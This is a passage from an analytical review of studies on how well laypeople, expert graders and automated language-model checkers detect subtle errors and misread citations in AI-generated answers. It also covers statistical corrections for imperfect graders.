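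Still, one of the published examples shows how a layperson can miss an error. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 answered that it might, but that this wasn't guaranteed. The doctor answered no, because this condition usually results from a collapsed lung and requires a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer sounds suitably cautious to someone who doesn't know that the surgery is for a different kind of emphysema.

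Laypeople did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, 115 people read 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn, and fever in a child. The advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. When the published counts are pooled, participants disagreed that the advice was accurate in 58% of judgements on inaccurate advice and 14% of those on accurate advice, a difference of 44 percentage points.

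The contrast with the 8 points in the earlier study doesn't show that people have become better at this. Participants saw three conversations about each health problem, two accurate and one inaccurate, and could go back and change their responses, so they could notice when one chatbot contradicted the other two. A patient with a single answer can't do that. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was accurate without a clinician's review, and may have chosen errors that laypeople can see.

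Participants rejected some errors much more often than others. About 77% rejected the inaccurate advice on heartburn, but only 42% rejected that on chest pain, and 36% believed the inaccurate advice on headaches with visual disturbance. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less. This is weak evidence about whether knowledge helps, because participants rated their own confidence and only six of the 115 said they were not confident.

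Neither study had an expert group to compare with the laypeople. The physicians who worked with Shekar and colleagues set the answer key, so scoring them against it would not measure their detection rate.

Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave the same answers to three reviewers with 1, 4 and 23 years of professional experience, all of them physicians. Each reviewed ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 70 real questions about medication from staff at a German university hospital, without knowing which answers came from the chatbot. They reported factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers, respectively.

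The most experienced physician flagged the most answers, but the one with four years of experience flagged fewer than the beginner. With only one person at each level, personal strictness could explain either result. The most experienced physician was also the only specialist in clinical pharmacology, so seniority or knowledge of the subject could explain the higher count. Nobody independently established which answers were wrong, so the extra flags could be correct detections or false alarms.

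### Errors missed with the source at hand

Experiments on medical answers without citations can't test whether non-experts would do better if they opened the source. Hosking and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also asked crowdworkers whether a response misrepresented information in the request. For news summaries, the request included the article, so this was close to asking whether the summary contained a misreading of the article. The crowdworkers again reported fewer errors than the researchers did.

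They evidently didn't always use the source, even though it was on the page. News articles seldom require specialist knowledge, so lack of effort is a more likely explanation than lack of expertise. However, the comparison also covers product descriptions and how-to guides, so the shortfall for news summaries alone may have been larger or smaller.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that access to the source can close the gap between experts and non-experts. It tested an exam meant to check whether researchers understand the papers they submit. Thirty-one researchers, most of them PhD students, answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper. Each set included two "planted-error" questions, which participants answered almost as well for the unfamiliar paper as for their own.

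The difference was measured by the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen score on a participant's own paper is higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two kinds of paper at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The AUC was 0.595 for the planted-error questions and 0.90 for the whole exam.

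The planted errors were wrong options in multiple-choice questions about exact details. One question asked which of four scales, such as privacy or fairness, had a reliability score of 0.82. Participants could find the answer by searching the manuscript with Ctrl-F, as several pointed out. Payan and colleagues concluded that these questions mainly measured attention and recommended dropping them.

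This is good evidence that a person can check a specific detail in a paper without knowing the paper well. A non-specialist who opened the source could probably catch an AI answer that gave the wrong number or named the wrong scale. But the exam told participants which detail to check and included the correct version among the options, whereas a reader of an AI answer must first suspect that a particular detail is wrong. Searching the text also does little to expose over-generalisation, because every term in the claim may appear in the paper. In addition, all the participants were researchers, who know how to navigate a paper.

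### Confident and fluent prose

Readers have less reason to open a source when the answer sounds authoritative. Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. A separate group of raters confirmed that the tone had changed. Crowdworkers undercounted factual errors by more when answers were assertive and by less when they were cautious.

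The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers seem to have treated a hesitant tone as a sign of error, so they missed real errors in confidently worded answers and probably reported errors that did not exist in cautious ones. Complex language had no such effect on their estimates.

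Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference, but their test was weaker. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was meant to be tentative, so many may not have noticed the change. Tone also didn't vary independently of accuracy and disclaimers. Their result gives reason to doubt that a few hedging words will make readers more careful, but it doesn't show that a confident style has no effect on readers.

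Other results fit the idea that people trust polished writing more, although none isolates the effect of polish. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, laypeople found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, whether or not the AI answers were accurate. The two sets of answers were similar in length and readability scores, but these don't measure typing errors or clipped phrasing. One doctor's advice on taping fingers, for example, contained several misspellings and a long unclosed bracket. Participants may have rejected some of the doctors' answers because the writing looked careless.

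In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), laypeople who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers'. The researchers note that they did not control the length or complexity of the advice, and that lawyers often hedge and present both sides. The experiments measured willingness to act, which may have been justified if the model's advice was good, so they don't show how often laypeople detect errors.

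### Missing knowledge

Even an attentive reader who opens the source and distrusts confident prose may not know enough to see an error. Experts often predict this. For example, five of the ten NASA scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts.

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, make a similar prediction about physics. They created two custom versions of ChatGPT using GPT-5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a repository for work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, avoid comparing them with mainstream work and give no references that led back to viXra.

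When the researchers asked whether a deeper law of physics could explain the fine-structure constant, the altered chatbot answered yes and summarised explanations from "across the literature". The physicists themselves answered that nobody knows yet. Two physicists on the team marked the answers out of ten. For the six questions on gravitational waves, they gave standard ChatGPT between 6 and 10 and the altered version between 0 and 2.

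Collins and colleagues did not show the answers to any lay readers. They write that there is no reason to think lay users could see the difference, and that the co-authors who are not physicists could not have done so without help. But those co-authors worked on the project and knew what the altered chatbots were for, so this is their opinion, not a test result. One of them, the sociologist Harry Collins, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and has twice passed tests of whether he could imitate an expert in the field, so he would very likely have noticed an answer that denied gravitational waves are ripples in spacetime.

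The prediction may well be right for most readers, but it concerns inadequate sources more than misread ones. The altered chatbots largely repeated the fringe papers' claims, so their answers would have looked sound to a reader who checked them against those papers. To notice the problem, a reader would have to know, or find out, that physicists don't accept the papers. The researchers made this harder by telling the chatbots to conceal where the papers came from, although the answers did name some of the papers' authors. Part of a lay reader's disadvantage would therefore come from the hidden origin of the claims rather than from ignorance of physics.

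The other questions in the *greCAPTCHA* exam give some direct evidence that knowledge matters when the text is available. Participants had to explain a choice of method, define a background concept or describe conditions in which the main finding might fail. The AUC rose to 0.934 when the planted-error questions were excluded. One participant had asked an AI to walk them through the unfamiliar paper beforehand but scored only 1.3 out of 100 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Judging when a finding might fail is similar to judging whether an AI answer has over-generalised it, so these questions are more relevant to subtle misreadings than the planted errors are.

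They mostly measure familiarity with one paper, though, rather than expertise in its field. Payan and colleagues gave some participants an unfamiliar paper from their own field and others a paper from a distant one. The first group scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.437). With only 16 people in one group and 15 in the other, the study could easily have missed a useful advantage for field experts. An AI system also graded the written answers, and 16 of the 31 participants disputed some aspect of its grading.

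The table compares these studies with the ideal design.

| Study | Who judged the answers | How researchers knew what was wrong | Source available | Main gaps in the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | 377 crowdworkers and 20 graduates | They planted the errors | No | No subject experts and no score for each error |
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers and the three researchers | Their own annotations | Yes, for news summaries | No independent experts |
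| Shekar and colleagues | 96 laypeople in the main test | Physicians' ratings | No | No expert group to compare |
| Denecke and Gabarron | 115 laypeople | Their own labels | No | No expert group and no clinical check |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | Three physicians | They had no answer key | No | No laypeople and one person per level |
| Payan and colleagues | 31 researchers | A language model generated the questions and wrong options from the paper | Yes | No laypeople and no open search for errors |
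| Collins and colleagues | Two physicists | The physicists' marks | No | No lay readers |

The evidence is strongest for inattention and the influence of a confident tone, partly because these are easy to test with crowdworkers and ordinary questions. Missing knowledge is harder to test because doing so requires specialists and errors that careful laypeople can't find by searching. None of these studies gives a percentage-point gap between experts and non-experts in detecting subtle misreadings.

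### One sentence, two readings

Experts and laypeople may also interpret the same sentence differently before either group considers whether it is true. *Generics in science communication* tested this with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Participants read conclusions from psychology and medicine in several wordings, including a generic version, such as statins "reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and a past-tense version. They rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

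Psychologists rated the generic versions 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.25 and 0.53 points higher than laypeople did. Both laypeople and experts preferred findings introduced with "this study suggests", so the laypeople's broader reading doesn't mean they wanted broader claims.

The researchers argue that expertise in the relevant field explains the psychologists' caution, because scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. But there were few of these other scientists, and their ratings were 0.23 points below those of laypeople, with a standard error of 0.15. They could therefore have been as cautious as the psychologists or no different from laypeople.

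When a conclusion was changed from the generic form to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 points more. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference between generic and past-tense health headlines in how widely the results seemed to apply. Results seemed to apply slightly less widely when the headline included the word "some".

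This complicates the suggestion by Peters and Chin-Yee that developers make models report results in the past tense. Experts would probably notice the limit that the past tense implies, but many laypeople might read "reduced" almost as broadly as "reduces". Stating a limit explicitly, such as which patients the researchers studied, would probably help laypeople more.

Neither study establishes that laypeople were misled, because a broad reading is correct when the finding applies broadly. But the results show a weakness in the ideal experiment. An expert might accept an AI summary's generic sentence about a treatment because they read it narrowly, while a layperson might accept it and believe the treatment works for everyone. Neither would flag an error, so the measured detection gap would be zero even though only the layperson held a false belief. Researchers could find such cases by asking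 each reader whom the finding applies to and comparing the answer with the people in the original study.

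## What expert graders miss and how to correct a measured error rate

Most studies of AI answers treat experts' verdicts as the truth, so any error the experts miss counts as a correct statement. Researchers can measure how often this happens by planting errors and counting how many the experts catch. In two recent experiments, experts missed more than half of the planted errors. A measured error rate can therefore be too low even when all the graders are well qualified.

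### How many errors experts catch

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both detection and false alarms in a July 2026 experiment. Its 12 experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, a different task from checking claims against sources. All had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, but they were not necessarily specialists in the videos' subjects, which ranged from cell division to Kepler's third law.

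The experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's score and reasons for each quality and rated their agreement, also from 1 to 5. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors passed a validity check. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores.

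If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the accurate AI scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error swaps the lowest possible score for the highest or the reverse, yet the experts missed 45% of these. Some experts who missed an error may have had doubts and chosen the middle of the scale.

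Dong and colleagues also excluded planted errors that an expert could not verify from the video alone. Experts would probably catch fewer of the errors that take outside knowledge to detect, as some subtle misreadings do.

The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was accurate. An expert who spots a bad AI score has good reason to keep their own, so a study that recorded only the final scores would have shown little sign of the errors the experts had noticed.

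Scoring the videos first may have protected the experts from the AI's influence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Someone grading an AI summary could reduce this risk by reading the paper and writing down its main finding before opening the summary.

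Reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients is closer to checking an AI answer. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in such drafts, and physicians caught about a quarter to a third of them, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The physicians caught missing information about as often as wrong statements.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well clinicians found naturally occurring errors. Across 75 reviews, three clinicians looked for important information missing from AI-written medical summaries. They found 50.4% of the omissions unaided and 60.3% when software highlighted likely ones. GPT-5's labels determined what counted as an omission, so some apparent misses may be cases where the clinicians would have disagreed with the label.

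Experts do much better on errors that are visible in the text. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors in reports seeded with omissions, insertions, misspellings and left-right confusions, while attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so a reviewer can notice it without checking the recording.

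| Graders | Material | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (Biro and colleagues) | AI-drafted messages to patients | Planted omissions and factual errors | About 25% to 33% |
| People with teaching experience (Dong and colleagues) | AI ratings of teaching videos | Planted wrong scores | 44% |
| Clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | AI medical summaries | Natural omissions | 50.4% |
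| Radiologists and residents (*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*) | Radiology reports | Planted slips, including misspellings | 80.0% to 89.3% |

None of these experiments planted misread citations. A subtle misreading is more like a wrong statement in a fluent message than a misspelling, so the lower rates are probably the better guide. But the experiments differ in so many ways that the table can't show why their rates differ.

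### Correcting a rate for imperfect graders

Researchers who know their graders' detection and false-alarm rates can use them to correct the measured error rate. An accuracy score alone is not enough, because it combines success on faulty texts with success on correct ones, and the correction needs the two separately. For example, Fox and colleagues report that two physicians were right 81% and 69% of the time when judging whether clinical texts in the *MEDEC* (2024) collection contained an error, but those scores alone can't be used to make the correction.

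In the correction, sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Graders' flags consist of caught errors and false alarms, so the share of all items that they flag is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

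true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The EduPanel experts had a sensitivity of 0.44 and a specificity of 0.90. If graders with the same sensitivity and specificity flagged 25% of items, the true error rate would be (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.34, or about 44%. If they flagged 15%, it would be 0.05 / 0.34, or about 15%. These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for any AI model.

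Among 1,000 items with a true error rate of 44%, the graders would catch 194 of the 441 errors and raise 56 false alarms, for a total of 250 flags. With a true rate of 15%, they would catch 65 of 147 errors and raise 85 false alarms, for a total of 150 flags. The raw rate in the second case, 15%, would be about right only because the 85 false alarms happen to offset the 82 missed errors, and more than half of the flags would be wrong.

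The corrected error rate depends heavily on whether the sensitivity fits the errors in question. The second column below uses the detection rate for the smallest planted errors in EduPanel as the sensitivity and keeps the specificity the same.

| Flagged rate | True rate if sensitivity is 0.44 | True rate if sensitivity is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 15% | 26% |
| 25% | 44% | 79% |

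Small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the corrected rate a lot, too. If graders flag 15% of items and their sensitivity is 0.44, the corrected rate is 19% if the false-alarm rate is 8% and 9% if it is 12%. Sampling adds uncertainty even if the graders' sensitivity and false-alarm rate are known exactly. If they flag 50 of 200 items, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 44% runs from about 26% to 62%.

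*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². With the EduPanel values, this is about nine times the variance of the raw rate. The corrected rate can therefore be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one dataset were negative because the researchers estimated specificity from only three labelled examples.

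With accurate graders, the correction is usually small unless the rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct the results of an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With these values, a raw rate of 20% hardly changes, but a raw rate of 5% falls to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches at that rate are false alarms.

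The detection rate also has to use the same unit of counting and the same grader instructions as the flagged rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge, warns against combining a detection rate per error type with a flagged rate per conversation turn. Combining a rate per statement with a rate per answer would cause the same problem. The instructions matter because giving graders a checklist can change their detection rate, as it did for the NASA scientists who checked answers about their own papers.

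The formula can't help if graders never detect a type of error. If they also never raise a false alarm, the sensitivity is 0 and the specificity is 1, so the formula divides zero by zero and the true rate could be anything.

### Estimating missed errors from two graders

Researchers can also estimate the number of missed errors without an answer key, by comparing what two graders found separately. Suppose one grader finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second grader found half of the first grader's errors. If they also found half of all the errors, their 15 imply a total of 30:

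estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the graders saw 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 errors, so the estimate is that both missed five.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. The paper also gives a variant, the Chapman estimate, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In this example, the Chapman estimate is 29.5.

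The method assumes that a grader is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other grader found it. That assumption fails when some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose an answer set contains 40 obvious errors, which each grader has a 70% chance of finding, and 40 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each grader will find 32 errors, and 20 will be on both lists. The estimated total is 32 × 32 / 20, or about 51, although the true total is 80.

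The estimate is too low here even if the graders never communicate. Most errors that both graders list are obvious, so the overlap makes the graders look better at finding errors than they are. If neither grader could see the subtle errors, the estimate would be 40, which counts only the obvious errors. Choosing graders with different knowledge, such as a statistician and a specialist in the disease, can reduce this bias. But if they mostly look for different things, the overlap will shrink and the estimate may be too high.

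False alarms also push the estimate up, because two graders seldom make the same one. Suppose four of the 20 errors the first grader flagged and three of the second's 15 were false alarms, and the graders shared none of them. Removing them lowers the estimate from 30 to 16 × 12 / 10, or about 19. Researchers therefore need to check the flags before they use the formula.

Estimating missed errors from the overlap between graders also requires a rule for deciding when two graders have found the same error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries. Their overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.199 under a strict matching rule and 0.340 under a looser one. Lower overlap produces a higher estimate of missed errors, so the estimate here would depend partly on how exactly two marks had to match.

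Small numbers also make the method unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of those and three others. The basic formula gives an estimated total of 16 errors (4 × 4 / 1), while the Chapman estimate is 11.5. We can safely conclude only that the human evaluator missed at least three errors and that there may be more.

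### Disagreement and shared blindness

If one grader flags a claim and another passes it, the second may have missed an error, the source may be ambiguous, or the graders may have different standards. To find out which, researchers can show both graders the relevant passage and the reason for the flag. If the second grader then agrees with the flag, they probably missed the error. If the first grader withdraws the flag, it was a false alarm.

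If both graders still disagree, the source may allow either reading. For example, a paper might report a benefit in "older adults" without giving an age, and an AI summary might refer to people over 65. One grader could reasonably call the age cutoff an invention and another a fair paraphrase. Checking the paper's data or asking its authors might settle the question, but grading the same sentence more carefully won't.

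The standard that reviewers apply can greatly change how many errors they confirm. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI models reviewed possible errors in clinical notes that other software had drafted. Changing only the review instruction raised the share of possible errors they upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human reviewers can also disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether an AI checker's flags were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a statistic similar to kappa.

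*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a way to measure ambiguity. A second pair of human annotators receives the same instructions as the AI, and their systematic errors indicate how much of the AI's error comes from the task itself. This is risky for subtle misreadings because annotators who lack the knowledge to see an error will make the same mistake as the AI, and the method will then treat a plain misreading as ambiguous. The researchers chose annotators with relevant expertise to reduce this problem, but experts can have the same gaps in their knowledge.

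In a study by Dong and colleagues, the narration of a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed DNA replication in prophase I. Replication happens before the division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the error. If the researchers had used agreement among experts to measure reliability, this would have looked like one of the most reliable judgements in the study.

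AI reviewers can also miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information, so adding another similar system might not have helped.

Agreement can also rise because graders have seen the same AI verdict. In EduPanel, after experts saw the AI's scores and reasons, their agreement on the unaltered AI ratings rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Their scores also moved closer to the reference scores, so some of the AI's influence was probably helpful. But seeing the same verdict would raise agreement even if the AI were wrong. Agreement statistics are more informative when graders record their verdicts before they see the AI's or one another's.

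Unanimous flags can be wrong too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined items that an automated checker had flagged in up to four test conditions. Of the items flagged in all four, 56.4% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. Repeated flags were therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but a third of the items flagged in all four conditions were the checker's mistakes.

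### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Detection rates from planted errors apply to natural errors only if the two are similar in type, difficulty and importance.

Planting an error usually means changing a detail, such as a number or a direction. Many natural errors also get a detail wrong. In the cardiology study, 42.4% of the 59 hallucinations that experts confirmed were wrong numerical thresholds. Another 23.7% concerned the strength or logic of a recommendation, and only 10.2% were fabricated attributions.

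Other natural errors are harder to imitate. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a patient's record that reported a decision to increase diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The dose had actually gone up because the patient tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. The false reason is the one a doctor might expect. Changing a detail would also not reproduce the kind of error found in a 2024 study of GPT-4's draft replies to patients. According to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, those errors tended to come from misjudging the clinical situation and its urgency rather than from wrong medical facts.

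The average detection rate depends on the mix of errors. Suppose experts catch 60% of wrong numbers and 20% of overstated conclusions. A planted set with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 40%. If natural errors were one-fifth wrong numbers and four-fifths overstated conclusions, the rate would be 28%. Researchers should therefore report detection separately for each type of error, so that readers can adjust for a different mix.

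Planted errors can also be less important than their designers intended. *RadMatch* (2026), a benchmark of radiology reports, used planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, but four radiologists who reviewed the reports graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. An expert may be right to ignore a trivial addition, but a simple detection rate would count that as a miss.

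Fox and colleagues, whose company Composo uses AI judges in its own evaluations, compared planted omissions with natural ones, using software that checked clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. The software flagged 24.6% of the notes with a planted omission and 2.7% of the intact ones. On real notes from three commercial products, the same rule flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes with no known error. The real notes were missing more facts than the notes with planted omissions, and some of those with no known error probably contained omissions that nobody had found.

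Such a shift can make the Rogan-Gladen correction useless. If one in five real notes had an omission, the software would flag about 28% of all the notes. Correcting that figure with the rates from the planted test gives an impossible omission rate of 117%. Human graders' rates may also shift between planted and natural errors. Researchers could reduce the shift by collecting natural misreadings that specialists have confirmed and planting close copies of them in new answers.

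## Automated checkers as substitutes for expert graders

Expert grading is slow. Ten headache specialists took over 120 hours to grade 40 short summaries. A language model can compare thousands of claims with their sources in that time, so most large audits of AI answers use one as the checker. These checkers catch crude errors well, but the evidence that they catch subtle misreadings is much weaker.

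### How a checker works

An automated checker usually compares a claim with its cited source in two steps. It first retrieves the passages that look most relevant to the claim. A language model then compares the claim with those passages and labels it, for example as "supported" or "contradicted", often with a short reason.

A checker can fail to find the relevant passage or misjudge whether it supports the claim. Suppose a checker receives 900 accurate claims and 100 misreadings, and can't find the relevant passage for one in ten of each. It flags every claim whose passage it can't find and judges the rest correctly. It will flag all 100 misreadings, but also 90 accurate claims, so 47% of its flags will be wrong. Better judgment wouldn't reduce these errors, because they all come from the search. Similarly, in *Verifiable by Construction*, a further search found support for many clinical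 claims that had seemed to lack it.

A poor search can hide errors. A claim that a drug helps all adults may match a sentence in the abstract, while the methods section explains that the trial enrolled only people under 50. A checker that retrieves only the abstract will miss this error, even if it compares the claim with the abstract correctly. Checkers should therefore report "passage not found" separately from "contradicted", and researchers should test retrieval and comparison separately.

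### VeriCite's benchmark of eight models

Liu and colleagues tested only the judging step. They gave eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each of the 1,453 VeriCite citations along with the passage that should support it. The models had to label the citation "correct" or choose one of the nine error categories. Liu and colleagues scored each label with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of a model's uses of the label that are right:

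F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, so the 25 partial-evidence citations together count as much as the 431 with no evidence. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models when they reasoned before answering.

| Label | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 431 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
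| Correct | 504 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Numeric error | 85 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Opposite | 92 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| Entity error | 116 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| Tortured phrase | 47 | 0.26 to 0.82 |
| Over-generalisation | 74 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Over-specific | 61 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| Partial evidence | 25 | 0.19 to 0.43 |
| Other | 18 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The open-weight model Qwen-3.5 had the best macro-F1 over all ten labels, at 60%. Liu and colleagues reported scores of 92% to 97% when they merged the nine error categories into a single "incorrect" label.

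The models may have noticed over-generalisation and partial evidence despite their low scores for both. A model that labels an over-generalised citation "partial evidence" has found the error but loses marks in both categories. The two are easy to confuse. A citation is over-generalised if the passage shows that the claim is too broad, and has partial evidence if the passage doesn't address part of the claim. Reasoning before answering mainly helped the models name errors. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for over-generalisation from 0.03 to 0.39, while the model's score for telling correct from incorrect citations fell slightly.

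It is hard to tell how many subtle errors the models missed because the published scores conflict. Merging the error categories into one "incorrect" label doesn't change which citations a model passed as correct, so the F1 for "correct" should stay the same. Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 0.86 on that label, so even a perfect 1.00 for "incorrect" would give a two-label macro-F1 of 0.93, but the reported figure is 0.96. The same problem affects all eight models. Based on the scores in the table, the two-label macro-F1 should be roughly 0.80 to 0.90.

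This difference affects how many subtle misreadings the checker could have missed. If the reported two-label results are right, Qwen-3.6-Plus misjudged only about 34 citations, so it must have flagged at least 126 of the 160 that were over-generalised, over-specific or partly supported. If the scores in the table are right, it misjudged between 120 and 165 citations and could have missed many more of the 160. A count of how often each type of error passed as "correct" would show how many it missed. A good overall score doesn't show this, because a checker that missed all 160 and caught every other error would still have a detection rate of 83%.

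Some models also identified a discrepancy but accepted the claim anyway. Qwen-3.6-Plus noted that a citation had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning", called this a minor typo and passed the citation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that a dataset had 278 more annotations than an earlier one, then accepted a claim of 300 as a reasonable approximation, as many people would. The annotators had accepted the "user questions" citation because they knew what an intent classifier does, but five of the eight models flagged it. Clearer instructions could fix some of these disagreements about standards, but judging the "user questions" citation correctly required knowledge of the field.

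VeriCite probably makes checking look easier than it is. Its annotators wrote many of the distortions themselves, mostly about machine learning, a subject language models handle well. They also supplied the relevant passage, which a checker in real use would have to find.

### Planted errors and natural ones

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compares models with experts. It introduces five datasets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that each answer was correct or marked its errors, so researchers can check whether a model that rejects an answer found the marked error or only guessed that something was wrong.

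The experts did better than even the best models on some combinations of task and dataset, but those models are now old, so the experts may no longer be ahead. The flaws were also serious enough to produce a wrong final conclusion, which a subtle misreading may not do. For example, an AI summary can misstate which patients a trial enrolled and still be right that the drug works.

The more recent *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents that writes research papers and checks its own drafts. One agent compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper, and another compares each claim with a list of what the study's data support. To test these two agents, Nguyen and Bagci took one finished paper, pointed five citations at the wrong source and widened six claims beyond their evidence, for example by changing a result on one dataset into a result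 on both. The agents flagged all 11 errors in each of three runs.

Eleven errors in one paper are too few to establish a detection rate. The citation auditor caught all five of its errors, but the 95% interval for its detection rate still extends down to about 48%, and three runs on the same errors don't make the sample larger. The planted miscitations were also closer to misgrounded answers than to misreadings, because only the cited sources were changed. The widened claims resemble over-generalisation, but of the paper's own results rather than a cited source.

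The claim auditor did worse on errors that nobody had planted. Two raters checked five AI-written papers by hand and found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. The auditor caught three of them. It also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the raters accepted, so by their judgement 24 of its 27 flags were wrong. One paper claimed that label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor had linked a similar sentence to a supported claim about logistic regression and then accepted the broader wording. When it checked the finished paper without the list of supported claims, it flagged the sentence.

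The list had become a substitute for the evidence. The same could happen in a research agent whose checker compares the final report with notes instead of the original papers. Nguyen and Bagci responded by making their system also list what the study had not tested. The auditor then caught four of the five sentences but also flagged 21 acceptable ones. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the raters' answers, so this result needs confirming on other papers.

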